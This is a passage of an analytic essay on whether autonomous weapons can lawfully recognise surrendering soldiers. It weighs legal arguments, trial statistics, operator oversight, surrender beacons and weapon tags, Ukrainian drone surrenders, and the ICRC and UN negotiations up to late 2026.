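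These records show that misidentification is common among attacks that go wrong, but not how often soldiers identify people correctly, because nobody counts the civilians whom soldiers looked at and left alone. They also cover civilians and friendly troops, not people surrendering. They are enough to reject the assumption that soldiers are reliable, but designers could not use them to set a reliability target for a machine.

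### Observing, recognising and judging

Trabucco and Heller complain that critics of autonomous weapons examine the machine's limits in detail but hardly mention the soldier's. They propose breaking each legal duty into tasks, measuring people and machines on every task, and working out which does better in which situations. For the tasks, they draw on the legal scholar Elliot Winter, who divides what a machine needs into observation, recognition and judgment.

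The Shejaiya case shows why the division is useful. The first soldier had a limited view of the flag, which is a failure of observation. The troops who heard the cries for help understood the words but took them for a trick, which is a failure of judgment. Better cameras might have helped the soldier see the flag, but they would not have changed how the troops interpreted the cries.

Trabucco and Heller consider observation a clear strength of machines. Their examples include a cruise missile that matches the ground below it against stored images, and an aerial robot that can detect dangling wires. But the missile detects fixed objects, and at 100 metres a man's forearm may fill only one or two pixels of a cheap thermal camera's image. On recognition, they cite a security scanner that identifies weapons on people passing through a doorway with nearly 95 per cent accuracy. A doorway is a much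 easier setting than a battlefield, since everyone passes the sensor at close range. Trabucco and Heller accept Winter's view that machines lag behind people in judgment, but they doubt that soldiers under stress exercise much judgment.

Noel Sharkey, a roboticist and one of the critics they answer, argued in 2012 that machine sensors could tell that something was a human but not much else, that there was no definition of a civilian that a programmer could translate into code, and that the common sense required might be beyond computation. Pose estimation has made the first point out of date. The second matters less for recognising surrender than for recognising civilians, because a surrendering person has to give a visible signal. The third is still a serious objection, since distinguishing surrendering from climbing or waving may require understanding the whole scene.

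According to Trabucco and Heller, a 2021 article by Steven Umbrello and Nathan Wood claims that armies cannot use autonomous weapons because the weapons cannot reliably tell when someone is hors de combat. Trabucco and Heller reject this claim too. They argue that recognising surrender takes no sensitivity to context, because a machine only has to know which actions clearly express an intention to surrender, such as raising a white flag or throwing up the hands. They say this will eventually be well within a machine's abilities "if it isn't already".

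They are right that the law does not require an attacker to know what a person is thinking. But the system still has to determine whether the person's raised hands signal surrender, and whether the person's next movement is a hostile act. They cite no test in which a system did either.

### Whose view counts

Wood has since moved much closer to their position. In *Bombs, Bots, and the Principle of Distinction*, he argues that the law regulates how people use weapons and not the weapons themselves. A rifle cannot tell a soldier from a civilian either. On this view, a commander must ask what a particular system does reliably, where it is likely to fail and whom it might then hit. Some uses will be lawful and others not, depending on the answers. He is responding to campaigners such as Human Rights Watch, who argue that autonomous weapons could not reliably distinguish lawful from unlawful targets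 at all. He also says that people who surrender must make their intention clear, and that some existing systems already recognise the signals. His footnote for the claim about existing systems refers to reports of what South Korean sentry guns "are claimed" to do.

The harder legal question is what an attacker "should" recognise if his sensor cannot show what a soldier on the spot would see. A man in a trench may be calling out that he surrenders, with his empty hands just visible over the edge. An infantryman 15 metres away would hear and see him, but a thermal camera may show him as a warm smudge.

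Wood answers with the Rendulic Rule, which comes from a trial of German generals after the Second World War. Under this rule, the law judges people on the information reasonably available to them when they planned, authorised or carried out an attack. Wood applies the rule to wounded soldiers. Infantry clearing a trench can hear screams and look before they fire, so they must spare some of the wounded whom a pilot on a strafing run could not be expected to notice. The pilot's method of attack is not illegal merely because it makes the wounded hard to recognise. The same reasoning would excuse a drone's failure to recognise a surrender that its camera could not show.

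The opposing argument is that the attacker chose the camera, and if only the sensor's view counted, an army could reduce its duties by buying worse sensors. Buchan's reading of customary law supports this argument, because it holds that a commander with time to spare ought to use whatever equipment is readily available. So does Sparrow's premise that surrendering soldiers are owed no less when the enemy sends a robot, though his argument is about ethics and he leaves the law to others.

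Wood concedes part of this. He says that a system's limitations are no excuse and help determine where a commander may use it. He adds that a weapon guaranteed to kill every enemy soldier would amount to denying quarter. Autonomous weapons will therefore arguably need at least a minimal ability to recognise people who are hors de combat, unless their users confine them to something like single strikes. The remaining dispute is over weapons that recognise some surrenders but fewer than a soldier would. Wood would decide case by case and accept considerable risk for a critical mission, which the second standard would not allow.

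Timing makes his position harder to apply to surrender. He argues that an autonomous weapon never "attacks" in the legal sense, because only people can do that, and everything after launch is the execution of a process. But a soldier may surrender 20 minutes after launch. If the law considered only what the commander knew about that soldier at launch, it would never require anyone to recognise the surrender, and the words "should be recognized" would not protect the soldier. The better reading is that the commander could know at launch that people under attack sometimes surrender and that this weapon would not detect it. His duty would then apply mainly to his choice of weapon. The problem is smaller with a remotely operated weapon because the operator is still making decisions when the soldier raises his hands, although the force also chose the quality of the video the operator sees.

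### How many trials would prove it

Whichever standard an army adopts, it would need evidence that its system meets it. The most favourable result a test can produce is no missed surrenders at all, and even that proves less than it seems to. If a system misses a share $p$ of surrenders, the chance that it gets through $n$ independent trials without a miss is $(1-p)^n$. The 95 per cent upper limit is the value of $p$ at which this chance falls to 5 per cent:

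$$(1-p)^n=0.05,\qquad\text{so for small } p,\qquad p\approx\frac{3}{n}$$

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3. After 300 trials without a miss, a tester can be 95 per cent confident that the system misses no more than about 1 per cent of surrenders under those conditions.

A system's reliability depends on the conditions it is used in. Wood points out in *Reliability Standards for (Autonomous) Weapons* that a system that worked very well can become unreliable within an hour because of a sandstorm. Testing four kinds of surrender signal at three distances, by day and by night, on open ground and behind partial cover already involves 48 combinations. The table gives the exact number of trials needed.

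| Upper limit on missed surrenders | Trials without a miss, one condition | Trials for 48 conditions |
|---|---|---|
| 12% | 24 | 1,152 |
| 1% | 299 | 14,352 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 143,760 |
| 0.01% | 29,956 | 1,437,888 |

The first row uses the error rate of the police officers when the cannon was off. If soldiers missed 12 per cent of surrenders, 24 trials per condition without an error would be enough to show that a machine did better, so the lowest standard also needs by far the fewest trials. As the standard approaches perfection, the number of trials soon becomes impractical. As Sparrow notes, no number of trials would prove that a system never fails, because it might always fail next time.

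A test that allows no misses will also often fail good systems. A system that truly missed 0.5 per cent of surrenders, half the permitted rate, would complete 299 trials without a miss only about 22 per cent of the time. A tester could instead plan a longer test that allows one miss, which takes 473 trials for the same 1 per cent limit. The tester has to decide this beforehand, because adding trials after each miss until the system passes would make the stated confidence too high.

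Repeated attempts cause a similar problem. A system that misses exactly 1 per cent of surrenders has about a 5 per cent chance of passing the 299-trial test by luck. If a company submitted 20 versions with that miss rate, there would be about a 64 per cent chance that at least one would pass.

The trials must also be independent, so repeated clips of the same person can't each count as a separate trial. If the system always recognises or always misses a given person's way of surrendering, 300 clips of 10 actors amount to only 10 trials, and 10 successes in 10 trials are compatible with a miss rate of up to 26 per cent. To support a 1 per cent limit, the tester might need about 300 different people for each condition, though the same people could appear in several conditions.

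These trials measure only missed surrenders, so software that reported every person as surrendering would pass all of them. Separate trials are needed to find out how many active fighters the weapon would spare.

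## Ways to depend less on recognising a gesture

An army that cannot run thousands of trials could rely less on software to recognise a surrender gesture. It could have a person confirm each attack, agree with other states on an electronic signal for surrender, or use the weapon only where surrender is rare or easy to recognise. Each option reduces some errors, but several add others.

### Surrenders to drones and robots in Ukraine

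Soldiers already surrender to remotely operated machines. In December 2022 Ukraine's General Staff published video instructions for a scheme in which Russian soldiers arrange by telephone to surrender to a drone. Once the drone's operator has acknowledged the soldier, he follows the drone towards Ukrainian troops. If its battery runs low, he waits for a replacement. Because he has arranged the surrender in advance, very little depends on his gesture. The scheme helps a soldier much less if a drone surprises him in a trench.

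In July 2025 Ukraine's 3rd Separate Assault Brigade claimed that it had captured a Russian position in the Kharkiv region and taken prisoners using only drones and ground robots. By the brigade's account, the men in the dugout held up a cardboard sign saying they wanted to surrender, and drones then guided them to Ukrainian lines. If this is accurate, a person watching the video understood a signal that a program measuring wrist height would have missed.

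In *Ukrainian combat robot captures Russian soldiers*, Kohlmaier (2026) describes a video from the front near Pokrovsk. Three soldiers leave a shelter with their hands raised, walk towards an armed ground robot, take off their equipment and lie down. One of them is bleeding. DevDroid, which makes the robot, published a pixelated version of the video, and Kohlmaier notes that its authenticity cannot be independently verified.

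The robot was reportedly a Droid TW-7.62, which has a machine gun, software that helps it find targets, and a human operator at a safe distance. It is unclear from the report whether the software labelled the three men as surrendering, what the operator did, whether Ukrainian soldiers were nearby, or what happened to the men afterwards. Most likely, an operator saw the raised hands and held fire. That would be evidence that a person can recognise a surrender through a robot's camera, but not that software can.

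A ground robot has two advantages over a drone that attacks by diving into its target. It films people from a low angle, where raised arms show at nearly their full length, and it can keep its gun trained on a man while the operator decides. But its gun may be able to hit a man who is too far away for the camera to show his gestures. DevDroid gives its larger model, the Droid TW 12.7, a range of up to 1,000 metres. At that distance, a 1,920-pixel camera with a 60-degree view would show a standing man about 3 pixels high. Even with a 10-degree view, his forearm would span less than 3 pixels. An operator firing at maximum range could therefore be confirming an attack on a man whose hands he cannot see.

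A human operator does not always spare a person who is out of the fight either. Hinck and colleagues cite an incident in the same war in which a drone under human control dropped grenades on an apparently injured soldier. If his wounds had left him defenceless, the law protected him even if he gave no signal of surrender. As with the Apache crew in Iraq, the operator may have seen the situation clearly. Human confirmation can correct a software mistake, but it does not prevent a person from deciding to attack anyway.

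### Which cases the operator sees

Some proposals would have a weapon request human permission only when a decision is too difficult for its software. Sparrow objects that the weapon would still miss surrenders unless it had to request permission before every attack. If the software is confident that a surrendering man is still fighting, it will not request permission to attack him.

In the earlier example of 1,000 people, 50 are surrendering, and the software misclassifies 5 per cent of them and 5 per cent of the fighters. Suppose the operator also misclassifies 5 per cent of each group, and his errors are independent of the software's.

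| Arrangement | Cases the operator checks | Surrendering people attacked | Fighters spared |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software decides alone | 0 | 2.5 | 47.5 |
| Operator checks only the surrender readings | 95 | 4.9 | 2.4 |
| Operator checks every proposed attack | 905 | 0.1 | 92.6 |

Checking only the surrender readings makes things worse for people who surrender. The operator never sees the 2.5 surrenders the software missed, and he wrongly overrules about 2.4 of the correct readings. He mostly releases for attack fighters whom the software would have spared. If he checks every proposed attack instead, he catches nearly all the missed surrenders, but he spares almost twice as many fighters as the software would have alone.

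The last row assumes that the operator stays alert, which is optimistic. Only one in 362 of the proposed attacks is on a surrendering person. At ten seconds each, the 905 checks would take two and a half hours, and the operator would find that the software was right in nearly all of them. If the operator began to approve every attack out of habit, the number of surrendering people attacked would return to 2.5.

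Trusting software too much has killed people in air defence. In March 2003 an American Patriot missile battery near the Kuwaiti border shot down a British Tornado aircraft and killed both crew members. The battery's computer had classified the aircraft as an incoming missile, and its human crew, who had about a minute to decide, accepted the classification. The British inquiry found that their training had not concentrated on identifying false alarms. The crew of the *Vincennes* had made the opposite mistake by misreading correct data. An operator therefore needs practice both in rejecting the software's label and in accepting it. Showing the operator the man before the label would be a sensible precaution, because it would let the operator form his own view first.

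### Lost links and haste

A weapon that needs human permission to attack also needs a working radio link, and someone has to decide what it does when the link fails. If it holds fire, a jammer protects everyone in the area, including a machine-gunner who is still shooting. If it attacks on its own, it becomes an autonomous weapon, and a surrendering soldier again depends entirely on the software to recognise the surrender.

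Sparrow points out that two of the main attractions of autonomous weapons are that they can work without communications and decide faster than people. Requiring a person's permission for each attack gives up both advantages. An army under heavy jamming would therefore be tempted to let the software take over when the link drops, and a drone described as having a human operator might make many of its attacks without one.

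Even when the link works, the operator's permission may mean little if he has to decide in a hurry. If the software requests permission three seconds before impact, he may have time to press a button but not to look for a second, half-hidden hand. An earlier request gives the operator longer to look, but it also gives the targeted man more time to surrender after the operator has approved the attack. The operator therefore needs to keep watching after he gives permission, and he needs a way to withdraw it.

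### Surrender beacons

A surrender beacon would replace the gesture with an electronic signal. In the version Sparrow considers, states would agree on a signal and a frequency, military units would carry transmitters, and autonomous weapons would spare any unit that switched one on. A weapon could detect the signal in darkness or smoke, when a camera might miss a soldier's raised arms. The signal would also distinguish surrendering from climbing out of a trench.

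Sparrow thinks surrender beacons are plausible for aircraft, ships and armoured vehicles, and would also make it easier for their crews to surrender to human forces. He considers it a stretch to imagine every infantry unit in the world carrying one, let alone every soldier, and "wildly implausible" that militias and insurgents would have the resources.

If a soldier has no beacon, either the weapon must still spare him when he raises his hands, which means its designers have to solve the recognition problem anyway, or he cannot surrender to it. Sparrow calls this second outcome disastrous for troops whose beacons are lost or broken, but thinks it debatable whether it would be unacceptable. No policy can make every attempt to surrender succeed, so someone might argue that designers who fit a beacon receiver have done enough. That argument is weak under current law, because Article 41 does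 not require a surrendering person to carry any equipment.

The Tornado's crew were relying on a similar device, a transponder that identifies military aircraft to their own side. The battery received no friendly signal, and the British inquiry concluded that the transponder had probably lost power. A weapon that treated a missing beacon signal as evidence that someone was still fighting could likewise attack a person who had surrendered but whose beacon had failed.

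A beacon also has to show who is surrendering. If one of four men in a dugout switches his on, a position accurate to five metres may cover all of them. The weapon must then either spare the three who are still fighting or rely on its cameras to identify the man who is surrendering.

### Electronic emblems and tagged weapons

Hinck and colleagues propose an electronic version of the red cross that several kinds of sensor could read. For a hospital, they suggest a radar signal that an approaching weapon would use, together with its own GPS position, to locate the source. The weapon would then check a database for a protected building registered at that location. Next, it would send a radio query to an identification tag at the hospital and turn away once the tag replied. If any step failed, a human operator could decide.

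They accept that wounded or surrendering soldiers cannot carry radar transmitters. For these soldiers, they suggest marking weapons instead. Manufacturers would fit a radio-frequency identification (RFID) tag to every portable weapon, and an attacking system would treat anyone without a tag as protected. A soldier who threw away his rifle would then be protected without having to make a gesture that software could read.

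This would help an unarmed man with two broken arms, whom a raised-hands rule would miss, but not a man who surrenders with his rifle slung across his chest, because the tag is still on him. Even if he drops the rifle at his feet, the tag reader may not detect that he has let go. Hinck and colleagues give RFID ranges from a few metres to about two kilometres, but detecting a tag within range does not show who is holding the weapon. They suggest that software could learn to distinguish injured soldiers from active ones by how their tags move. They cite a system that detected unusual behaviour by elderly people at home, where conditions are very different from combat.

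A beacon marks people a weapon should spare, so its failure could lead the weapon to attack one of them. Weapon tags mark the people the weapon may attack, and it could spare one of these people if their tag failed.

| Test | Surrender beacon | Tag on every weapon |
|---|---|---|
| Soldier without a device | The weapon attacks him unless it can also recognise gestures | The weapon spares him, even if he is still fighting |
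| Irregular fighter | He probably has no beacon, so he cannot surrender this way | His old rifle probably has no tag, so the weapon spares him while he shoots |
| Jamming | It hides people who are surrendering | It hides people who are armed |
| Misuse | A fighter switches on a beacon and keeps fighting | A fighter removes or shields the tag and keeps fighting |

Jamming is a particular problem for beacons because soldiers already use it against drones. A jammer that protects a unit from attack could also block the signals of soldiers in the unit who want to surrender. Misuse probably makes weapon tags unworkable. Hinck and colleagues acknowledge that their scheme needs every manufacturer to take part and every existing portable weapon to be tagged. But a soldier would have a strong reason to remove the tag from his rifle, since under the scheme he would be safer without it.

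Digital certificates, like those browsers use to check websites, could make beacons harder to fake. A trusted body would issue each certificate and could later revoke it. Hinck and colleagues consider a central authority more practical than a blockchain and suggest the ICRC, which already has this role for the traditional emblem. Size is a problem, because a standard certificate takes up one to two kilobytes and a passive RFID tag holds about one.

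They also suggest that the authority could revoke all the emblems of a side that abused them. Doing this with surrender beacons would be very dangerous, because the law protects each surrendering soldier individually, and he does not lose that protection if another unit uses its beacons in an ambush. A certificate also proves only that the beacon is genuine, so it cannot expose a soldier who feigns surrender with the beacon his own army issued him.

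Misuse may also be hard to detect. Anyone can photograph a red cross on an ammunition store, but a radio signal is invisible, and a drone with a poor link may turn away without its owners learning why. Hinck and colleagues add that a force could switch off its weapons' receivers and blame a software failure. Each side would have reason to suspect the other of cheating and would find it hard to check.

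### Attacking only some targets

A force could instead limit what its weapons attack. John Canning, an early participant in the American debate, proposed that autonomous weapons attack only other uncrewed machines, forces that are firing, or the enemy's weapons rather than the people using them. He imagined robots that would destroy rifles with diamond-tipped saws.

If a weapon attacks only uncrewed machines, the question of surrender does not arise. But this requires certainty that nobody is on board, and Sparrow notes that a robotic tank may look much like a crewed one. Some future vehicles may operate with or without a crew.

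A person who is firing has clearly not surrendered, so the second limit should prevent most missed surrenders, though a gunner may still drop his gun in the seconds before the munition arrives. The main drawback is military, because Sparrow expects soldiers to learn to stop firing whenever such a weapon comes near, which they may lawfully do. The weapon would still be useful for stopping enemy fire, but it could not attack troops who were moving or taking up positions without firing.

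Aiming at equipment reduces the danger to people but does not remove it. A small charge that wrecks a tank's cannon can kill the crew, and a strike on a ship's guns can put a hole in the ship. Sparrow similarly objects that "non-lethal" weapons such as rubber bullets and gas sometimes kill. People who have surrendered have a right not to be attacked even with non-lethal weapons.

Sparrow thinks the most promising approach is to confine autonomous weapons to settings where surrender rarely arises or where its signals are easy to recognise, such as a tank's reversed turret or a ship's lights. His example is the American CAPTOR, a torpedo-releasing mine designed to attack only submerged enemy submarines. A submarine normally surfaces to surrender, so the mine was very unlikely to strike one that had surrendered. In air-to-air combat there is no widely agreed way to surrender, so a machine that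 cannot recognise surrender puts pilots at little extra risk. These restrictions would help the soldier in the trench only by keeping autonomous weapons away from him.

### From launch to impact

The time between a weapon's launch and its strike also matters. Sparrow describes a weapon as being on a "tight leash" if it strikes soon after launch and chooses among a few targets that a person is already watching. That person can check for surrender before launching it. A weapon on a "long leash" may search a wide area for hours or months and attack targets that nobody had identified at launch.

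Sparrow compares the first kind to a torpedo. At maximum range, the American Mk 48 might run for up to 40 minutes. If the enemy ship surrendered in that time and the torpedo could not be called back, Sparrow thinks destroying the ship would be a tragedy but not a war crime, provided it had given no sign of surrender at launch. By this comparison, a drone operator who checks a trench, sees no sign of surrender and launches a munition that arrives 30 seconds later has done what the law of war can reasonably require.

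However, forty minutes is not a short time, and the torpedo is acceptable mainly because a person assessed that particular ship before firing. The comparison is also weaker if the crew can still steer the weapon, because an operator who has a working link and sees the white flag go up must abort.

Suppose that two soldiers an hour surrender in an area and wait three hours for troops to collect them, and that nobody there has surrendered when the weapon is launched. The expected number of surrendering soldiers is 0.017 after 30 seconds, or one for every 60 launches. It rises to two after an hour and six after three hours, then stays at six because troops collect people as fast as others surrender. Sparrow makes the general point that the risk grows with time but not in proportion to it. In places that friendly troops cannot reach, however, which is where long-range weapons are most attractive,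 the number keeps growing and reaches 20 after ten hours.

Sparrow raises two objections to the long leash. The first is that a commander may calculate that the weapon is unlikely to hit anyone who has surrendered, but nobody has checked the particular person it attacks. If the duty to take precautions is owed to that person, an acceptable average risk does not fulfil it. The second is that such a weapon may deny quarter. He is undecided, because a low enough risk might justify using the weapon, but it still seems wrong to him to launch a weapon that could strike months later whether or not its target has surrendered.

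The ICRC's position paper *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2026) takes a stricter view of the law. It holds that an attack begins when a person activates the weapon, and that this person must ensure that every strike the weapon could make will be lawful, throughout the area and time in which it is active. The person must allow for reasonably foreseeable changes, which would include surrender, and so could not rely on Wood's argument that everything after launch merely carries out a process.

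### Prisoners of a machine

The Ukrainian cases suggest that a machine can handle part of a surrender, though Coleman thinks accepting one requires a unit on the spot. A drone can lead a man to troops who will take him prisoner, and a ground robot can guard a man until troops arrive. But a robot with a machine gun cannot search prisoners or bandage the bleeding man in the Pokrovsk video. People still have to come for the soldiers, who otherwise remain in an area where the next drone may have no information about their surrender.

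An army might adopt Coleman's view to avoid having to recognise surrender, but Sparrow argues that this would backfire. He believes that if enemies could not surrender to an autonomous weapon, the rule against denying quarter would prohibit using it with little human supervision. He also rejects the premise that they could not surrender, and holds that a weapon that cannot take prisoners must still recognise surrender. Sparrow's view is the better one when soldiers are alone under a drone, because Article 41 does not require the attacker to be able to take prisoners.

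Whether sending such a weapon amounts to denial of quarter depends on what the rule requires. A commander may use a drone that cannot recognise surrender while wishing that it could. He has not broken the rule if it forbids only a deliberate refusal of quarter, but he may have broken it if it also requires him to safeguard the opportunity to surrender, because he knew that the drone would not respond to any signal. Combatants generally have no duty to offer the enemy a chance to surrender before attacking, which supports the narrower reading. But not offering that chance is different from using a weapon that cannot respond when someone tries to surrender.

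The ICRC takes a middle position, arguing that attacking people with weapons that cannot recognise surrender or incapacity "may" violate the rule, depending on the circumstances and manner of use. It sees the greatest danger in swarms and other large-scale use. This fits the rule's wording about conducting hostilities on the basis that there will be no survivors. One munition that fails to recognise one surrender hardly amounts to that, but sending several hundred to clear a valley in which no signal could stop them might.

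### The ICRC's proposed ban

The ICRC wants a treaty that bans autonomous weapons designed or used to attack people directly. It argues, in part, that a surrender gesture may make sense only in context and that a person's status can change within seconds. It suggests that a soldier laying down his weapon to raise his hands might look similar in sensor data to one preparing to shoulder his weapon and attack.

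It goes further and states that only humans can reliably assess such context. It cites no measurements for this, and its source on ambiguous gestures is Sparrow's 2015 article. The shooting of the hostages in Shejaiya and the police experiments give reason to doubt that humans are reliable either. But the proposed ban does not depend on this comparison alone. The ICRC also argues that whoever activates the weapon does not know whom it will strike or when, and so cannot judge that person's status in advance. Better recognition software would reduce the resulting risk but would not give the user that knowledge.

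The proposal would not cover every weapon that might kill someone who is surrendering. The ICRC's *A Key Opportunity to Prevent the Development of Unacceptable Autonomous Weapons* (2026) explains that the aim is to ban the most unacceptable autonomous weapons and restrict the rest. Those still allowed could target only objects that are military by nature, such as missiles, radars, tanks and warships. Tanks and warships have crews, however. A weapon that recognised the shape of a tank would not count as targeting people under this scheme, but it could still kill a crew who had opened the hatches and were standing beside the tank to surrender.

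### The UN talks

States have discussed these weapons for more than a decade under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty that restricts arms such as mines and blinding lasers. In July 2026 their group of experts produced a draft list of elements for a possible agreement. In its *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026), the ICRC welcomed the draft's provisions on human control and on testing in realistic and variable conditions, but objected that the draft did not ban targeting people. The ICRC found it hard to imagine realistic combat in which such weapons would not pose a significant risk to civilians and to wounded, sick or surrendering combatants. It proposed a new paragraph banning weapons triggered by a person's presence, proximity or contact, or whose target profile represents a person.

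The experts adopted their final report by consensus on 4 September. The United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, an automatic transcript of a preparatory meeting held the following week, records states' differing views of it. Austria complained that a few delegations had forced late changes and that important paragraphs had disappeared. Russia saw no convincing case for new prohibitions and wanted each state to choose its own form of human control. Each state could then decide whether an operator had to look at each person before an attack.

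The conference ended in Geneva on 21 November 2026. According to Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026), states gave the experts two years to develop an instrument and to recommend whether it should be legally binding. The ICRC regretted that states had not agreed to negotiate a binding treaty immediately, and repeated its call for a ban on systems that target people. The News International's *UN talks fail to ban AI 'Killer Robots'* (2026) reports that nearly 100 states had pushed for binding rules and that the United States, Russia and Israel opposed them. The convention works by consensus, so any of the three could block the proposal.

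As of December 2026, the talks had produced no binding rule on how an autonomous weapon must respond to surrender, and Article 41 and customary law still applied. A future treaty might also leave out much of the problem. The GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), an earlier draft, defined these weapons as systems that can identify, select and engage a target without intervention. The ICRC's position paper similarly excludes software that only advises a person. A drone whose operator approves each attack would fall outside both definitions, even if he approved every target the software gave him.
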